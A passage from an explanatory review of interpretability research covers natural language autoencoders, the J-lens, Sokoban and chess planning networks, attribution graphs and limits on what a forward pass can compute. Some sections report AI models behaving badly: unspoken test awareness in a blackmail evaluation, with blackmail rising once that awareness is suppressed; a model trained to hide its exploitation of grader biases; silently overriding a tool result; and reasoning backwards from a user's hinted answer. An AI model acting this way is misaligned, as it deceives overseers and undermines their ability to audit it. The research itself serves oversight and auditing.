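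They report quality as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 60–80%.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's output close to the style of these summaries. This makes the descriptions readable, but it also teaches the verbalizer to imitate Claude's predictions about a model's thoughts.

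In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit as the likely punchline. It also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt. To test the rabbit prediction, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering worked about half the time, producing endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The description had therefore captured something that influences the rhyme. But replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt "mouse" version did not change the rhyme, so either the reconstruction is too rough or the plan is partly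 stored elsewhere.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what information to expect. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Opus 4.6, for instance, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they do not establish that an NLA reveals anything new.

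*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides better evidence of that. In its tests, Qwen3-8B had to identify attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text. The activations therefore contain information that the model doesn't report when asked, although it may not use that information for anything else.

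### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an NLA to look for suspicions the model did not voice. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, Opus declined to blackmail the executive and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To count such cases, the researchers obtained descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and classed the transcript as aware if a grading model found the suspicion in any of them. Under this rule, if the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. As a control, the researchers applied the method to 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The method classed more than 5% of transcripts as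 aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed any suspicion.

Steering the model towards or away from representing a test also changed the rate in the expected direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that all of these results would look the same if the activations represented something simpler, such as the prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's typical format. The objection is serious because nobody can observe the model's belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations or conditions. In the blackmail scenario, it was even lower than the rate at which Opus openly voiced suspicion, apparently because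 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

Another finding from the audit was easier to confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

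NLAs also helped in a controlled test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the models that grade responses, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could find the root cause of this behavior without the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the root cause did not appear in the output of NLAs trained on a later layer, so whether an audit succeeds can depend on the layer chosen.

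### How the J-lens works

An NLA does not show which part of an activation led to which claim. The J-lens avoids this problem because it is a fixed calculation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July, designed it to find the parts of an activation that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

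$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the activations at position $t$ would change those of the last layer, $L$, at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The average covers 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

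$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The averaging separates what an activation represents from how it is used in one particular prompt. If the model is about to say how many legs a spider has, its representation of a spider makes "8" more likely. In most other contexts, the same representation would make "spider" more likely, so this is the effect that remains after averaging. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the last step directly, which works well only in the later layers.

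The calculation gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of all sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. It has meaningful content only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. There, the next layer amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and certain attention heads copy them to later positions.

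Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Swapping intermediate steps

When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If $V$ contains the two directions and $c = V^{\dagger}h$ their amounts, the new activation is

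$$h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where σ swaps the two entries of $c$. If the amounts were 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 similar prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% for Haiku 4.5.

The swap could also work if the "spider" direction happened to contain some of the direction for "8". In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the animals or other intermediate concepts typically worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers.

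The researchers also built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. They swapped each part in two experiments. In the first, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it. The second used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider.

| What the researchers swapped | Swapped-in item among the five likeliest words | Swapped-in answer ranked first on two-step questions |
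| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the variance in these representations, yet it has little effect unless it can change the J-space further on.

The lens can also show several steps in a row. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5's readout showed 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. The J-space seems to matter less when a model can write such steps down. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions in Sonnet 4.5 harmed its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This supports the idea that the written text can serve as working memory.

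But a word in the readout may not affect the answer. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A missing word also doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. A model that breaks lines at a fixed width must track each line's length, yet the lens showed no numbers until someone asked for the length.

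Gurnee and colleagues also ran the blackmail scenario on Sonnet 4.5 after removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This is stronger evidence that recognizing a test affects behaviour than the NLA counts are. However, removing the direction for "fake" might also make a model less suspicious in general.

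### Criticism of the workspace claim

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory. But he expects the lens to miss concepts and to produce many false positives, partly because a concept may not correspond to a single token. For example, many models split 22 into two tokens, one for each digit, but may represent it internally as one number.

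Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for the swaps. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying the country as France. In Claude, the difference in depth is evidence against this explanation. But on some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, swapping the country worked about as well as swapping the capital.

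Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark but point to several differences between brains and language models (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Information circulates in the brain's workspace but cannot do so within a model's forward pass. People can hold only three or four items in mind, far fewer than 25. Anthropic responded with further experiments, in which only about six unrelated words from a list were present at once. These objections mostly concern the comparison with the brain and matter less for reading a model's intermediate steps.

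Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, and that they judged where the workspace ends partly after seeing the results.

### Fluent but wrong descriptions

Researchers can check an NLA's claims about the input text, but they have no comparable check for its claims about what the model is thinking. Many of the claims about the text are false. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often right when they described general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false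 one, but the difference was not reliable enough to tell whether an individual claim was true.

A verbalizer may also fill gaps with content that would be typical of any model processing such a text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this with models that hint at secret words. The same verbalizer read activations from three fine-tuned versions of one model while all three processed the same text, and it gave three different answers, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text alone. The test relied on a verbalizer's ability to work on models it was not trained for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that natural language autoencoders lose little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned models.

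*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training oracles on better conversations and using activations from several layers and positions, but predicts that these changes will only partly solve the problems.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so little of the information depends on exact wording or order. But this test would miss a description that is consistently wrong. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the model is confident" whenever the model is about to backtrack, and the reconstructor turns that phrase back into the right activation. Reconstruction would work just as well from a French translation, even though the description misleads readers.

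Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* calls an explanation good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld reply that such an explanation may still misdescribe what the activation does, because accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation.

Editing a description and predicting the effect is a stricter test, since an inaccurate description should lead to wrong predictions. Besides the rabbit experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a prompt that asks for an odd number but states that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. After they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, it gave odd numbers more often. They conclude that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward.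 Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering vector may act like an added instruction, in which case the original activation need not have been a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Intermediate results without a procedure

In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer instead of the tool's. To check this, the researchers needed attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly features in one part of a network influence a particular output. The graphs indicated that Opus had attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its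 own.

The NLA had supplied a good hypothesis about what the model stored, and the graphs gave evidence about how it chose between the two numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs describe single points in a computation and cannot reveal the algorithm that connects them. Oracles have the same limitation. Nanda places the J-lens among methods that find a model's variables rather than its algorithms.

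The readout for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 shows the order of the intermediate results, but not how the network adds 4 and 17. The network could recall a memorized sum or work through the digits. In Countdown, even the direction of the reasoning could remain unclear. A readout with 35, 3 and 38 would fit a model that makes 35 and then adds 3, but also one that subtracts 3 from the target, 38, and then looks for a way to make 35.

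## Reconstructing a learned algorithm in full

Researchers read the procedure from the weights of a small network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban through reinforcement learning, and found that it reasons forwards and backwards at once.

### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area.

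The network, called DRC, is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The network updates a square by combining the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same small set of weights, or kernel, everywhere on the board.

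Like a reasoning model, DRC repeats a fixed computation many times, but it carries its results forward in its internal state instead of in text. Its designers did not give it a simulator of the game or a search procedure, but it still behaves as if it plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that DRC's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it sees the first position ten times before it has to move.

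### Finding the plan and editing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on such a network. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers at that square in one layer, yet both did far better than probes that used the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

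The agent forms its plan gradually. When the researchers made it wait five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one.

To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route where that route begins. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. In half of the levels the choice was about the agent's own route, and in the other half about a box's route. The control used random directions of similar size:

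| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely between directions. The agent had only two routes to choose from, so an edit that disturbs the short one may be enough to send it down the other. Edits along the probes' directions still worked much better in most cases.

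### Reading the procedure from the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained DRC network and found that they could read its plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the plan includes pushing a box to the right from there.

Erasing what these 59 "path channels" remembered from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels' memory lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Editing path channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing along a probe's direction (86.3% against 82.5% for box movements, and 53.2% against 20.7% for the agent's own movements). The probes had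 put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Since each path channel has a simple meaning, the kernels between them amount to rules:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend these beginnings by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that make a turn, so a route turns only when it can't go on.
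3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last steps, which lets another route develop.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each channel suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

A separate group of channels stores moves planned for much later, so a second box can cross the same square in another direction without the two plans interfering.

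We can illustrate the extension and erasure with a simplified corridor in which the kernels pass on 0.8 of a square's activation. The activation is 1 at the box, 0.8 at the next square, 0.64 at the one after that, and so on. If the route runs into a wall that contributes −1, the backward kernel passes −0.8 to the square before it. If that square was at 0.64, it drops to −0.16, and the route becomes one square shorter.

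Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether negative values cause the backtracking by making them positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change kept the neighbouring part of the plan active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as settling conflicts between directions.

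The inventories of operations in reasoning models do not include a rule like this one, which specifies both what makes the network abandon a route and how it does so.

### Predictions from the mechanism

The mechanism suggests that the agent takes whichever route connects first. This is usually the shortest route because routes grow at a limited speed, so an observer of the agent's moves would conclude that it prefers short routes. The training reward also encourages short routes by subtracting 0.1 for every step. To separate the two explanations, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one.

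The mechanism also explains a failure on large boards. In our corridor, the activation ten squares from the box is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so a long route fades before it connects. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the decay factor from 0.8 to 0.96, and the activation at ten squares becomes 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66. The real network was trained only on small boards, and in one type of level it succeeded at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30. After the researchers strengthened the kernels that update its state, it solved the same type at 40 × 40. The appendix gives the multiplier as 1.2, but the main text gives 1.4. Too large a multiplier is harmful. In the corridor, 0.8 × 1.4 is more than 1, so the activation would grow with distance. In one run of the real network with a multiplier of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

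Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels, so the algorithm is not an accident of one training run.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account a partial reverse-engineering. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and they cannot explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The work also depended on the network's state having the same layout as the board, and a language model's activations have no comparable layout.

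### Look-ahead in a chess network

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can also learn to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It has 15 layers and treats each square of the board like a token. The full engine also runs an external search, but the researchers switched this off and examined single forward passes.

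This network learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's tree searches. Its training data therefore already reflected look-ahead, unlike the reward in Sokoban. The study shows that a forward pass can contain look-ahead, but not that a reward alone would produce it.

The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is the player's own next one. Three findings suggest that Leela considers this move before choosing the first:

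- When they replaced the activations at the third move's destination with those from a slightly different position, the log odds of the right first move fell by an average of 1.88 in layer 10. That is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square averaged only 0.55.
- One attention head passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting this single connection did more harm than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.
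- A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues did not describe the algorithm precisely or test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

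Even a correct account of look-ahead may not predict the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles" in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still seemed to work on these puzzles, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. But the late layers shifted towards safer play, and most of the right moves began a sacrifice. Steering against one of these safety preferences recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

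The training objective does not explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. They think the preference for safety makes sense in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong, but they have not worked out how the network implements it. Similarly, a researcher studying Countdown might find the circuit that arrives at 5 × 7 + 3 and still not know what the model will answer.

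### Attribution graphs

For language models, researchers have mostly managed to explain only one output on one prompt at a time. They do this with attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. Most nodes in these graphs are features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and the arrows show how strongly one feature contributes to another.

To build the graph, the researchers first train a substitute for the part of each layer that transforms the numbers at each position separately. This substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, computes sparse features and uses them to predict what the original components would add to the activations, in the same layer and in later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers add error terms to correct its mistakes and fix the attention patterns at the values they have in the real model. The effects of features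 on each other are then linear, and the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose one feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.6, another has strength 1 and a connection of −0.3, and an error term adds 0.1. Then the total is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, and we know how much each source contributed.

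Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers remove whatever contributes little to the chosen output token. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes but keeps 80% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

A graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the model. On a small 18-layer model, the best substitute without error terms chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts, although the test excluded easily predicted tokens. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

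### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. When the model completes "36+59=", the graph shows two parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

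When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph does not show this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to compute the last digit.

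Graphs can also reveal planning. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Steering these features at the line break changed the rhyme, but steering at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the features to show it.

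### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another experiment, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Claude cannot compute this cosine directly, but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

According to the graph, Claude got 0.8 from the hint. Features for the suggested 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the digit 8. Suppressing any of these groups of features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. But when the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute, Claude gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

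A hint test can show that a suggestion changed the answer. Here the graph also shows the steps in between, including the direction of the reasoning. But it doesn't explain why Claude used the hint at all, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers also chose a prompt for which they already had a clear guess about the mechanism, so the case doesn't show that they could detect backward reasoning where nobody suspects it.

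Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations are also local. An attribution graph describes one prompt and would have to be checked again on the next, while the Sokoban kernels apply to every board.

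### From one token to a whole trace

An attribution graph explains one output token, and a reasoning trace can have thousands. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. At that rate, graphing every token of a 5,000-token trace would take about 69 days. Text-only models may take less time to analyse, but the graphs grow as more text precedes each token.

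Besides being slow, the method may rarely explain a whole strategy. If the model's strategy depends on three key tokens and each graph has a one-in-four chance of giving insight, the chance of understanding all three is below 2%, assuming the chances are independent. In practice, the graphs for one trace may tend to succeed or fail together.

Sampling makes a reasoning trace partly random. After "Too high" in the Countdown trace, the model might begin its next sentence with "Go" 60% of the time and "Try" 40% of the time. A graph can explain these probabilities, but not which of the two words was sampled in this trace. An account of the strategy would have to cover both continuations, and ten such two-way choices allow 1,024 paths.

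Early tokens also influence later ones through both the text and the activations stored at earlier positions. A graph for the "35" in the Countdown trace can include the influence of "keep the 3 for last", but it treats those words as given. To find out why the model wrote them, we need another graph with those words as its target. The token that links the two graphs is sampled randomly, so we cannot simply extend the linear arrows through it.

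The method's inability to explain attention also becomes a bigger problem, because when a model backtracks, we may mainly want to know why it attended to a particular failed step. A later extension of the method partly explains this, but makes each graph even larger.

### Attempts to follow influence through long traces

One way to reduce the work is to build graphs only where they seem most useful. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected tokens and combines them into a compact graph for each sentence. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to label each group of features by what it responds to and what it promotes. This saves human effort but does not solve the problem of length. Its main tests use short tasks, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city.

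*Global CoT analysis* describes a shift towards coarser methods. Resampling experiments study one trace across hundreds of forward passes, while global analysis looks for patterns across several hundred traces. The post compares studying only the smallest parts of a model to looking for the cause of a disease in the interactions of atoms. Coarser methods may well be better at finding where a strategy changes, but they don't show what the network computes there.

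Other methods keep the graph but use whole tokens as nodes instead of internal features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) estimates how much each generated token depends on the prompt and on the tokens generated before it, then follows these influences back to the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does something similar for models that reason about images. If $W_{ij}$ is the direct influence of token $i$ on a later token $j$, a simple version of the total is

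$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

where $W^2$ covers paths through one intermediate token, $W^3$ paths through two, and so on. The sum ends because influence runs only from earlier to later tokens. Suppose the target 38 has a direct influence of 0.1 on the "35" in the Countdown trace. It also has an influence of 0.5 on "keep the 3 for last", treated as a single node, and that phrase has an influence of 0.6 on "35". The total influence of the target is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

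If we left out the indirect paths, we would underestimate the target's role. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes this as a common failure on long reasoning, where intermediate tokens get credit for influence that should be traced back to the prompt. Its method, FlashTrace, also needs less computation because it attributes a whole span of output tokens at once. Attributing them one by one takes a number of operations that grows with the square of the span's length.

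These methods can follow a long trace because they leave out most of what happens inside the network. They might show that the target had a large influence on "35", but not whether the model reached that number by working forwards or backwards.

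## What a model can compute without writing

The methods so far all study one trained network at a time, while complexity theory gives limits that hold for every transformer with a given number of layers, whatever its training. These limits concern serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model that answers without writing out reasoning first has only the serial depth of a single forward pass, and some problems seem to need more.

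### A sum and a chain of swaps

Suppose five cards lie in a row in the order ABCDE, and we have a list of swaps to make, each between two positions. If we swap positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3, we get BCADE. If we do the same two swaps in the opposite order, we get CABDE. The obvious way to find the final order is to carry out the swaps one at a time, so a list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 steps.

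Adding 1,000 numbers is easier to divide up. Five hundred people could each add one pair, 250 people could then add pairs of results, and after ten rounds a single number would be left. A circuit with gates that count any number of inputs at once can add the numbers in a fixed number of rounds, however many numbers there are.

Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, so swaps can also be combined in pairs, and ten rounds would be enough for the cards too. But nobody has found a way to handle the cards in a number of rounds that stays fixed as the list gets longer, and the standard conjecture is that none exists.

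### The limit on one forward pass

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but the number of gates must stay below some polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^3$. Each gate computes either the NOT of one input or the AND, OR or majority of any number of inputs. Majority outputs 1 if more than half of the inputs are 1. Sorting, multiplication and long sums are in TC⁰.

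Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer cannot compute anything outside this class, as *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a context of at most polynomial length, and numbers stored with about $\log n$ bits. Each layer mostly multiplies and adds, which a circuit of fixed depth can do. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is also fixed, and a longer input only makes it wider.

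The card problem is in TC⁰ only if TC⁰ equals a class called NC¹, which allows the depth to grow with $\log n$ but limits each gate to two inputs. No one knows whether the two classes are equal. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another problem that a single pass probably cannot solve: deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

### What written steps add

A model can write down the new order of the cards after each swap, so that each forward pass has to carry out only one swap. Without text, a chain of dependent steps can run through the layers only once. Writing $T$ tokens lets the chain run through up to $T \times L$ layers in a model with $L$ layers, or 36,000 for a model with 36 layers and a trace of 1,000 tokens.

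Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer with $T$ written steps can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention looks up the earlier outputs that the next gate needs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, examine how the power of a model grows with the length of its trace. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects the known results, some of which assume a simplified form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest:

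| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What transformers can solve | Type of attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Ordinary |
| About $n$ | Every regular language, but nothing that takes more than quadratic time | Simplified |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P | Simplified |

All three rows assume numbers with about $\log n$ bits. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A regular language is a problem that a machine can solve by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory. The card problem is a regular language because the machine only has to store the current order of the cards, which is one of 120 possible orders.

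These results show what some transformer could do with the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether training, including reinforcement learning, would produce such weights.

### How long the trace has to be

A wide circuit can replace the extra forward passes of a short trace by trying every possible trace, which explains the first row of the table. Suppose a model writes only 0s and 1s and always picks the likelier of the two. With 10 tokens, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible traces. A circuit can examine all of them at once, checking for every token whether the model would have written it after the tokens before it. Only one trace passes, and the circuit gives the answer that follows from it. This takes a fixed number of rounds. With 1,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible traces, far too many for any circuit to check.

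*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum trace lengths for several algorithmic problems. The bounds rest on no unproved assumptions and are optimal up to logarithmic factors, so a model could not solve these problems with much less text than the known methods use. However, the bounds apply to hard attention, in which a head reads only from the positions with the highest score, while current models spread their attention over many positions.

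He and colleagues prove a weaker statement about ordinary attention. If a model does better on a task than any circuit of fixed depth could, the number of steps in its trace that build on one another must grow with the input, so training cannot compress the trace into a fixed number of tokens. For the card problem, this again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

### Why hard problems force results into the text

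If a problem needs 1,000 steps in a row and one forward pass can do at most 100 of them, the model needs at least ten passes. The text it writes carries results from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next.

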